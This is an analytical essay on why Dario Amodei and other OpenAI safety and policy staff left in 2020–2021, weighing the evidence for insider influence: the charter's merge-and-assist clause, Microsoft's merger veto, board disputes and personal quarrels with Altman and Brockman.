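# The 2020–2021 departures of OpenAI safety and policy staff as evidence on influence from within

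## Who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and what they had hoped to do there

Between December 2020 and early 2021, about a dozen people left OpenAI, the AI lab that released ChatGPT in 2022. They included Dario Amodei, its vice president of research; his sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy; the policy director, Jack Clark; and the safety researchers Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. Most of the group founded or joined Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable AI models.

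People who worry about AI still argue over the departures because many of them had supported getting careful people into the companies that build it. Some think the staff who left had discovered that insiders could advise OpenAI but could not bind it. Others see a quarrel about power, credit and trust, or think safety-minded staff had sped up what they feared. Those who judge the strategy more kindly see Anthropic as one of its results.

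### OpenAI from 2015 to 2020

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and wealthy backers pledged $1 billion. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did not want a few corporations to control advanced AI. The founding statement, reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), described the laboratory's research as free from financial obligations. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, three people who later left, Dario Amodei, Olah and Christiano, attended a dinner in Menlo Park in about July 2015 where Altman raised the idea of creating the laboratory.

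OpenAI's funding soon looked insufficient. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, put the computing cost of a single video-game project in the millions of dollars, and noted that Sutskever alone earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. OpenAI paid market rates for server time, while Google and other rivals owned their data centres. Musk, the largest donor, reduced his commitment and left the board in February 2018.

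That year OpenAI published a charter that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity. Under the merge-and-assist clause, it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, which was an odd promise for a laboratory in a race. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also argued that safety and policy advocacy would not be enough on their own, and that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have an effect.

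In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, which was 100 times the investment for the first round. Anything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake at one time, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on the board with five outsiders, including Holden Karnofsky, head of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. None of the staff who later left were on the board. The company then employed about 100 people in three areas, which it called capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy.

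Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus", so it intended to license some of its technology instead. In May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, then the most powerful language model in existence. In June, eleven months after Microsoft's investment, OpenAI (2020) made GPT-3 a commercial product by offering access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back while the model stays on OpenAI's machines. In September OpenAI (2020) also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

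The capped-profit structure lasted until October 2025. The business then became a public benefit corporation with no limit on investors' returns, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the business and owns 26 percent of it.

### The roster

Accounts differ on how many people left. When OpenAI (2020) announced Dario Amodei's exit on 29 December 2020, it said "a handful" of colleagues were leaving too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, an interview about a year after Anthropic began, Daniela Amodei counted seven people who moved over together. According to a Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima in 2026, the two siblings left with nearly a dozen others. The figures are consistent if seven people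 started the company and the rest followed within weeks.

Most of the names and months below come from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong whose readers compiled the list from tweets, LinkedIn profiles and one another's reports. These sources are weak evidence for exact dates. "About December 2020" means that readers reported the person leaving around the time of OpenAI's notice but didn't give a month.

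| Name | Work at OpenAI | Kind of role | Left | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Safety team lead, then research director, then vice president of research | Safety at first, later mainly capabilities | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Recruiting and engineering management, co-lead of an early language project, then vice president of safety and policy | Safety and policy, after capabilities | December 2020 | Anthropic |
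| Jack Clark | Policy director | Policy | About December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model | Safety | About December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Lead engineer on GPT-3 | Capabilities | About December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling laws, the measured regularities by which language models improve with computing power, data and size | Capabilities | About December 2020 | Anthropic |
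| Tom Henighan | Technical staff, safety team | Safety | About December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Ben Mann | Technical staff, member of security and safety working groups | Mixed | About December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | Unclear | January 2021 | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Policy team | Policy | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the alignment team | Safety | Early 2021 | Not Anthropic: founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit |
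| Jacob Jackson | Technical staff | Unclear | About December 2020 | Not Anthropic: own project, Same Energy |

The common description of this group as OpenAI's safety staff is only about half right. It fits Olah and Clark, who was a technology journalist before he became OpenAI's policy director, according to his own biography. It doesn't fit Dario Amodei. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduced him as team lead for safety research, but by the time he left, OpenAI was crediting him with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction together with Sutskever. Brown similarly went from co-writing a well-known safety paper with Christiano and Amodei in 2017 to working on the engineering of GPT-3.

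The safety staff did not all leave together. Christiano, who led the alignment team, left to do more theoretical research, but the team continued its work on making AI systems do what people intend under Jan Leike. Christiano later advised the US government on AI testing. He returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company.

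### The inside strategy

The inside strategy is the attempt to make AI development safer by placing concerned people, money or board members inside the companies that build it. In its best-documented early case, Open Philanthropy (2017; renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted the relationship more than the research it would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit roughly once a week, and expected to press for alignment research, intensive analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

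Open Philanthropy saw only a small number of organisations in industry that were openly trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would be fairly likely to have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Because it considered plans for ten or more years ahead unreliable, a close working relationship, which would let the funder react to events, seemed more valuable than any particular line of research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a leading laboratory's involvement would make safety work respectable and give safety researchers better careers. It wrote that it would often spend heavily on a project that would probably not change much, if success could matter enormously.

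Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fit largely because of its technical advisers' views. It did not say whether Dario Amodei and Christiano had advised on that question.

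The grant drew immediate criticism. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, namely endorsement as a safety venture. The premise is doubtful, since Timelines Wiki puts OpenAI's 2017 spending on cloud computing at $7.9 million, less than one year's instalment of the grant. The point about endorsement still holds, though, because a funder can provide both useful money and a useful reputation.

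How much difference the $30 million grant made depends on what would have happened without it. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later forum discussion, one commenter who had reviewed communications from around 2016 and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start up without the grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have had to raise its next round sooner. Another participant compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at a million dollars a draw, with a small chance each time of producing a model impressive enough to attract an investor like Microsoft. By that analogy, the grant paid for more draws and so raised the odds, but only slightly if OpenAI had access to much larger sums anyway, as its founders' pledges suggest it did.

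The board seat is even harder to assess. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky described him as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging other leaders to spend time on them, and added that counterfactual influence on a board is tough to establish. That description may well be accurate, but it would fit almost any outcome at OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy had set itself firmer questions in 2017. It would ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or to changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking, and whether it still agreed with OpenAI's leaders about risk. Renewal after three years would depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. Because the first question counted changes in the funder's own thinking, Open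 Philanthropy could answer yes if it had learned a lot from watching OpenAI, even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

People still try to influence OpenAI from within. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He asked outsiders to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is stricter than the one Open Philanthropy wrote down in 2017, and better for assessing the departures in hindsight.

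### Four routes of influence

Concerned insiders can change a laboratory by setting its research agenda, influencing what it releases, writing its rules, or shaping whom it hires and what its staff consider normal.

The leavers' main early achievements were in research. The page for 80,000 Hours' 2017 interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Amodei as first author, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which Christiano, Brown and Amodei wrote with Leike and others from OpenAI and DeepMind. The second paper describes a way to train a system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two samples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to do well by those predictions. This method became reinforcement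 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In *AMA*, a public question session in spring 2021, Christiano said he had stayed at OpenAI so long largely because he wanted to get strong teams working on the alignment of the most advanced models. He saw a reasonable chance that people would fail at alignment simply by doing a poor job at crunch time. He thought that even if the problem needed big new ideas, these teams would be the ones to test and adopt them. By that standard, the research route succeeded if OpenAI did safety work it would otherwise have skipped, applied it to its strongest models and continued it after its champions left. It failed if the work ended when they left or never reached the models OpenAI sold. RLHF is hard to judge by this standard because making a model follow people's wishes also makes it a more useful product, and a company might adopt the method for that reason alone.

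OpenAI's 2020 API release is a poor test of whether caution or revenue decided how it released models, because both were reasons to choose an API. OpenAI admitted customers gradually and reviewed every proposed application before it could go live, asking how risky and how open-ended it was. It promised to cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). OpenAI had worried about malicious use of GPT-2, the previous model, and reasoned that it could withdraw access to an API but could never recall a published model. The first reason it listed for choosing an API, however, was that selling access would help pay for its work. OpenAI repeated both motives in a later submission to a US government agency.

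Evidence that working from within succeeded would be a release that OpenAI delayed, narrowed or cancelled, to its own disadvantage, because its staff objected. If insiders only attached conditions to launches that others had already decided on, working from within failed. A middle case is a launch that executives postponed after reading a persuasive memo. This shows that the memo's author has influence, but not that the author has binding power, meaning the ability to stop or force a decision rather than just be consulted about it. The author may need that power the next time, if a memo doesn't persuade the executives.

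The people who left had helped write the rules. According to the Journal account in To Vima, Dario Amodei felt he had contributed more to the charter than Brockman, and it annoyed him to hear Brockman discussing it on a podcast. A rule like the merge-and-assist clause succeeds if OpenAI follows it even when doing so is against its interests, and fails if OpenAI then rewrites or ignores it. A clause that OpenAI never had occasion to use is evidence of neither. The merge-and-assist clause had weaknesses from the beginning, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. In 2019 OpenAI likewise reserved the right to update its corporate structure "as the world changes". OpenAI removed its cap on profits in 2025, and Euronews (2026) reported that its new principles no longer include the promise to step aside for a safer project.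 Both changes came years after the departures, so it remains unclear whether the rules would have held if the people who left had stayed.

Hiring and norms are the hardest to observe from outside. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that people who had joined in safety roles were more likely than the company as a whole to cite existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as a substantial reason for coming. He added that some employees began to care about it only after they arrived. This second group matters most here. The early safety staff changed OpenAI if concern spread to colleagues who had come for other reasons and those colleagues acted on it. They did not if it stayed within a circle of friends, or if their reputation mainly helped OpenAI recruit talented people for work it would have done anyway.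 One way to check is to look at who raised safety objections at OpenAI after 2021, and how many of them had joined since the people in the table left.

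## The view that insiders could advise but not bind

One explanation of the departures is that OpenAI gave its safety-minded staff senior positions but no power to bind the company. Dario Amodei directed research, Jack Clark ran policy and Holden Karnofsky sat on the board, so they could get a hearing for almost any worry. On this view, though, they could only advise once a decision affected the company's money. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's 2019 negotiation with Microsoft.

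Most of the detail comes from two magazine investigations. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote one for The New Yorker in April 2026, and *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes long passages from it. Kevin Roose wrote the other for The Atlantic that September, after interviewing more than 150 people. The journalist 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarise Roose's article in Chinese. Much of the evidence in both investigations comes from the notes and emails of Amodei, who now runs a competitor of OpenAI.

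### The Microsoft negotiation

While Altman was negotiating Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, Amodei gave him a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safer project and help it. Altman agreed.

In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. When he raised it with Altman, Altman denied that it existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled, in the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. Altman says he does not remember the confrontation.

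Roose's account differs on what Altman said. In 龙's summary, Amodei insisted that Microsoft must not be able to veto a future acquisition of OpenAI, and Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei believed that Altman had either given in because he was eager to close the deal or never raised the point, and had then lied about it. In 量子位's summary of the same article, Altman promised to deal with the demand, then failed to get it into the contract and let Amodei think he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman again says he does not recall the dispute.

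The differences between these accounts matter a great deal for judging Altman's honesty, because telling a colleague that Microsoft has refused a term is ordinary bad news, while denying a provision on the page in front of you suggests dishonesty. They matter much less for judging Amodei's power. In every account, he pressed for the clause, the contract did not protect it as he had asked, and he had no formal way to hold up the deal.

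OpenAI let Amodei put a ranked list of conditions to the chief executive during a billion-dollar negotiation and read the contract before it closed. Few employees have that much access, which is why the episode fits this view well. If a research director with that access could not protect one clause, a more junior employee with a good memo had little chance.

Amodei later denied that the Microsoft deal caused the departures. His denial does not refute this view, because the deal matters here only as evidence of how much influence his rank gave him.

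### What a merger veto does to the promise

OpenAI said in its charter that it feared late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a suitable project came close to AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project."

If a careful rival had a good chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI was some way behind, OpenAI's board could most fully keep its promise by merging with the rival or letting the rival buy OpenAI. A merger would hand over the researchers, models and computers at once and leave one fewer competitor in the race. According to 龙's summary, Roose's article also treats an acquisition as the most likely way for OpenAI to carry out the clause.

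Microsoft would see the same merger differently, because it would have paid for a share of OpenAI's future profits and the board would be asking it to give up that share just when AGI, and perhaps enormous profits, seemed close. With a veto, Microsoft could refuse or hold out for terms the board couldn't offer. The duty to humanity described in the charter is OpenAI's, not Microsoft's. OpenAI could therefore merge only when it suited Microsoft, even though the clause exists for situations in which helping a rival is very inconvenient.

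Microsoft could sue to enforce its contract with OpenAI, but the charter was a public statement of principles and named no outsider who could hold OpenAI to them.

A fair objection is that the charter never mentions mergers; the word comes from the clause's nickname. Despite the veto, OpenAI could still have stopped training competing models, shared its safety research with the rival or lent it staff. The provision also didn't affect most of the charter's other commitments, such as publishing safety research and working with other institutions, so Amodei's "eighty per cent" is better read as a measure of how much he cared about the clause. Investors commonly want a say over mergers for reasons unrelated to AGI, so Microsoft may not have been thinking about the charter at all. If Amodei described the provision correctly, it removed the strongest way of keeping the promise and left OpenAI with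 weaker ones that it could more easily abandon halfway.

OpenAI kept citing the clause after the deal. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with the cap on investors' returns, among the ways the company had tried to structure itself so that its incentives matched a good outcome. Outsiders reassured by this had no reason to suspect that an investor might have a veto over the most obvious way of carrying out the clause. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, two months after Euronews reported that the company had left it out of its new principles.

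There is no known case of the clause and the veto coming into conflict. The closest came in 2023, when OpenAI's board was trying to replace Altman. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic as part of an effort to persuade him to become chief executive. The idea did not get very far. The board was looking for a new leader and had not declared that Anthropic was about to reach AGI, so the episode is weak evidence of how Microsoft would have used its power.

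In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", and Farrow and Marantz suggest that this was another point at which the charter arguably called for OpenAI to stop competing. Their reading is a stretch, because the clause depends on a particular rival being ahead and Altman had not said who was ahead.

### Karnofsky's vote

Karnofsky got his board seat through Open Philanthropy's grant, and it gave him a vote on how OpenAI organised itself, which Amodei did not have as a research director. Karnofsky's part in creating the capped-profit company is therefore a more direct test of the inside strategy than anything that happened to Amodei.

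While OpenAI was converting to the new structure, Karnofsky objected that it severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the New Yorker passage in thezvi. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. An attorney for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate, and the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. Farrow and Marantz call this a potential falsification of business records. OpenAI disputes their account. It told them that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and gave them the minutes.

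The minutes are little help in settling the dispute, because it is about whether they are accurate. The employees' memories are better evidence for OpenAI's side, although reporters got them through the company.

If the notes are right, Karnofsky voted "no" but could not stop the conversion, since he had one vote on a board of about eight. His dissent might still have led someone outside the company to look harder at what the nonprofit was giving up, but a false record would have taken away that small power. If the minutes are right, he had a formal power to object and chose not to use it. That would also be a poor result for the inside strategy, but it would not support the claim that insiders lacked the means to object.

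Karnofsky's reported complaint was also about price: he thought the nonprofit was getting too little. A larger share might have given the nonprofit more money and a stronger claim on the business later, which is a reason for somebody worried about AI to care, but it would not by itself have made any model safer. The vote is therefore weaker evidence about safety than the Microsoft negotiation.

### Altman's promises and Amodei's notes

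Without a veto, Amodei had to rely on Altman's word, and by 2019 he doubted it. When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei met and agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders, according to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima. Between 10 and 20 percent of OpenAI's 60 employees had lost their jobs in layoffs that Musk had set in motion. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman did. Soon afterwards, Brockman mentioned in a meeting that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

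Farrow and Marantz describe a secret handshake deal in which Altman got the title of chief executive and agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both judged it necessary. All three confirmed to the reporters that the pact existed. Altman disputed the description, saying he took the job only because others asked him to. Brockman called the pact informal and "purely altruistic", and said that he and Sutskever had objected when Altman proposed it. The board was alarmed when it later learned of the pact, because hiring and firing the chief executive was the board's job.

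Altman could technically have kept both promises, since two people can have the power to remove a chief executive without running the company day to day. But Amodei had presumably wanted to keep Brockman and Sutskever from having final authority, and Altman had offered them something close to it. He had also given them a power they could try to use, however informal, whereas Amodei had only an assurance about what Altman would do.

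Amodei began keeping notes on occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. The notes, made public only years later, cover more than the Microsoft dispute. In one entry, Altman summons Dario and Daniela Amodei and tells them he has it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they are plotting a coup. Daniela brings in the executive, who denies saying this. One person briefed on the exchange told the New Yorker reporters that Altman then denied making the accusation, and that Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman said this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

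Amodei also complained about the private test of GPT-3. He asked Altman for the list of customers with approved access and received one, but later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned. According to 量子位, he suspected that managers had bypassed the review process to bring in business. If so, the people responsible for checking customers did not have reliable information about who the customers were, which is a more basic problem than lacking a veto.

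Farrow and Marantz compared Amodei's notes with a collection of messages that Sutskever assembled about Altman before the board tried to fire him in 2023. They found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", but no single conclusive piece of evidence in either. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also quoted that description. Amodei and Sutskever were never close, so their similar conclusions carry some weight. Notes from the time are also better evidence than memories from years later. But Amodei chose what to record, and he was quarrelling with the same people over projects, credit and reporting lines.

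The notes also complicate the view they seem to support, because Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." If he was right, OpenAI needed a more trustworthy chief executive, and staff might have done well as advisers to one. People who blame the lack of binding power expect the same trouble under any chief executive who needs a billion dollars. The two explanations can both be partly true. Staff who can only advise depend on their boss to tell them the truth and keep agreements, so a boss they cannot trust harms them more than he would harm people with a veto.

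Amodei's conditions for staying fit the second explanation better. He had written to colleagues in 2019 that commercial pressure might one day override their safety gains. In 2020, before he resigned, he gave Altman a list of conditions, according to both 量子位 and 龙. One was that the safety team should have the power to block new product launches, but OpenAI refused.

That demand is the clearest sign that Amodei himself saw the problem as a lack of binding power. It doesn't clearly show OpenAI's attitude to safety, however, because Amodei would have led the team with the veto. Accepting would have given one executive, already in conflict with several others, control over every launch. 龙 also reports that Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped to push him towards a compromise. OpenAI might have turned down this veto and still accepted one held by the board or an outside panel, but nothing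 in these accounts suggests that anybody proposed that.

### What insiders did manage to change

The charter is a partial counterexample. OpenAI said that it drew on feedback from many people inside and outside the company, and Amodei helped write it. Without insiders like him, OpenAI might never have made the merge-and-assist promise in public. The promise also gave him something to bargain with in 2019, because Altman could not easily tell a colleague that he meant to drop a commitment the company had published a year earlier. But the people who wrote the promise had no part in enforcing it, and others negotiated the contracts.

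Insiders could also block small decisions. In 2020 Altman met the rapper Kanye West and suggested giving him early access to GPT-3. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award, and his behaviour was erratic. Clark, the policy director, objected, and West did not get access. Clark had influenced who could use a powerful model, but OpenAI lost only one celebrity tester, so the episode is weak evidence of what would have happened if he had objected to a large customer.

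The best evidence against the view is a much bigger proposal from 2017, which staff called the "countries plan". Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. That autumn an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how it might help AI companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. According to the Journal account in To Vima, the presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, reasoning that selling to all of them would not upset the world order. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

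Five people described the plan to Roose as an auction of rights to OpenAI's future technology. In 龙's summary, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money to build it. Clark told the New Yorker reporters that Brockman wanted to create a "prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation would have to pay, because not paying would be dangerous. In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives, arguing that the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

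Brockman says he was not serious. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. These denials are hard to reconcile with the New Yorker account, which relies on several people involved and on documents from the time. In that account, executives grew more enthusiastic about the approach and discussed it with at least one potential donor. thezvi, who does not admire Altman, concluded from that reporting that the plan was rather serious.

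Accounts also differ on how the plan ended. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI abandoned it within the month, after several employees talked about quitting. Both Chinese summaries of Roose's article say that OpenAI shelved it when Microsoft became involved. Microsoft did not invest until mid-2019, about a year and a half after Amodei's email, so its money is unlikely to explain a sudden retreat in 2017, though it may well explain why nobody revived the idea.

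### Persuasion or the threat to leave

If Farrow and Marantz are right about the timing, staff stopped a plan that the company's leaders liked. It is unclear whether they did it by persuading anybody. Hedley, an employee who had hoped OpenAI would drop the plan, didn't think so. He told the reporters that Altman "would lose staff", and that this always weighed more with Altman than the danger of war between great powers. That is one critic's guess about another man's motives, but it fits the sequence of events. Amodei and others had made their arguments, and in the New Yorker account the plan ended only after people began to talk about leaving.

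Staff who threaten to leave are doing more than giving advice. They cannot force a decision, but they can make it harmful enough to the company that executives sometimes give way. In 2017 the harm would have been serious, because OpenAI had only about 60 people before that year's layoffs and no products to sell, and a few resignations could have ended a research project. The plan was also easy to understand, and staff heard about it at a company meeting while there was still time to object.

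It helped that people could dislike the idea of selling a dangerous technology to Russia without holding unusual views about AI. Kate Klonick of the legal publication Lawfare treated the plan as a matter of national security when she interviewed the two New Yorker reporters in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. The Microsoft provision was a weaker cause for a revolt. Few employees would have seen that line in the contract, Amodei found it when the deal was nearly done, and a colleague would have had to take the charter's description of a final race quite seriously to resign over it.

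Amodei threatened to leave at least twice more. In 2018 the threat got him Altman's promise about Brockman and Sutskever. In 2020 he and his future co-founders prepared for talks with Altman in a private Slack channel named "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", meaning what you will do if the talks fail. Their alternative, starting a company, was credible, but OpenAI still let them go.

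To keep these staff in 2017, executives had to give up one fundraising idea that had not yet raised any money. In 2020 they would have had to give Amodei's team a lasting say over every product, just as OpenAI was starting to sell access to GPT-3. They also had Microsoft's investment to help them withstand the team's departure. Staff could defeat a particular proposal by threatening to resign, but the threat did not get them a permanent veto. Once Amodei's group had resigned, its members could not make the threat again, and the colleagues who stayed had to raise their objections without them.

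## The view that the split was about power, credit and trust

Many of Dario Amodei's quarrels at OpenAI had no obvious connection with safety. He fought over who could join a project, who got to meet a former president and who received publicity. If fights like these caused the split, the departures are weak evidence of whether people worried about AI can make a laboratory safer from inside, because ambitious executives fall out in every industry.

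The best source for this view is the Wall Street Journal account of March 2026 in To Vima. Its reporters, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Hagey, who has also written a biography of Altman, found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, alongside personal slights and power struggles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

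### Keeping Brockman off the language project

Greg Brockman and the Amodeis began as friends. Brockman knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe and later recruited her to OpenAI. After Dario joined in mid-2016, he and Brockman stayed up late training AI agents to play video games.

Brockman and Dario Amodei fell out badly over language models. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for OpenAI's GPT series, and Brockman wanted to work on it. Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out entirely. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei to let him in. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, told Brockman he couldn't join and offered to step down as its head rather than have him on it. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way.

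At a staff meeting, Amodei then listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. This mortified Radford, who felt that senior executives were using his preferences to fight each other. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

The only reason Hagey and Jin report from Amodei's list concerns working relationships, not risk. The outcome also counts against the idea that safety-minded staff could only advise. Although Amodei could not get one clause into the Microsoft contract, the Amodeis had a good deal of power over staffing and used it to keep a co-founder off OpenAI's most important project against the chief executive's wishes.

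### Credit and the 2019 promotion

Amodei told people that Altman underplayed his role at OpenAI. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. He asked who the slides were for, and learned that Brockman and Altman were going to see Barack Obama. Amodei was angry that they had left him out.

The following year Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November 2019 he emailed the terms to the board. Amodei would report directly to Altman and be treated the same in publicity as co-founders Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had promised to stop disparaging projects that his colleagues wanted to pursue but he thought would fail.

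These terms cover rank, publicity and manners. None of the terms that Hagey and Jin report protects the charter, gives Amodei a say over releases or strengthens the safety team, though he may have pressed for those things separately. Five months earlier he had found the merger provision in the Microsoft contract and concluded that Altman had betrayed most of the charter. He still accepted a job that tied him more closely to a man he had reason to distrust, and gained mostly status from it.

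The promise about other people's projects suggests that Amodei's colleagues already found his criticism hard to take. It could also have weakened him as a safety advocate, because Altman could have cited it whenever Amodei warned that someone else's project was dangerous.

### The plotting accusation and the peer reviews

Hagey and Jin report that a few months after the promotion, Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Both siblings denied it. Altman then disowned the accusation, and the meeting ended with the siblings shouting at him.

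There may have been a real attempt to remove Altman. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a November 2023 New York Times report that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out, and that they left after they failed. The Times cited three people familiar with the attempt. It linked the attempt to the departures, but the shouting match took place earlier, in early 2020, so the siblings may have been telling the truth when they denied plotting.

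If those three people are right, Amodei's group left after losing a fight over who would run the company. That would be strong evidence for the power view, but the fight was legitimate, because part of a board's job is to replace a bad chief executive. Altman also had reason to worry about what the directors were hearing, because one of them, Holden Karnofsky, was Daniela Amodei's husband.

By March 2020 relations among the executives were so tense that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one of Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the fight grew so intense that Brockman offered to withdraw it.

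Amodei's temperament probably made all this worse. In APPSO's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times profile, former colleagues remember him as energetic and extremely stubborn, and say he sometimes retreated to the office library after arguments and watched YouTube videos to calm down. But in 龙's summary of Kevin Roose's Atlantic article, someone who had talked to Amodei explained the rows differently, saying that every day brought a new crisis and that Altman would do something else crazy within 24 hours unless Amodei threw a fit.

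### What Amodei asked for in order to stay

In late 2020, as a group formed around Amodei to start a company, Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei insisted on reporting to the board instead of to Altman, and refused to keep working with Brockman.

Roose's article adds the demand for a safety-team veto over product launches. Amodei may have asked for all three things, so the two accounts are compatible. But they leave very different impressions, because only in Roose's does he want a safeguard as well as freedom from his boss and a rival.

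Reporting to the board would have put research beyond the chief executive's control. Companies sometimes have their chief auditor report to the board so that executives can't suppress bad news. But Amodei would have been running the research rather than checking it, which would have made him more like a second chief executive. The board also would not have been a neutral supervisor, because in 2019 its members included Altman, Brockman and Amodei's brother-in-law.

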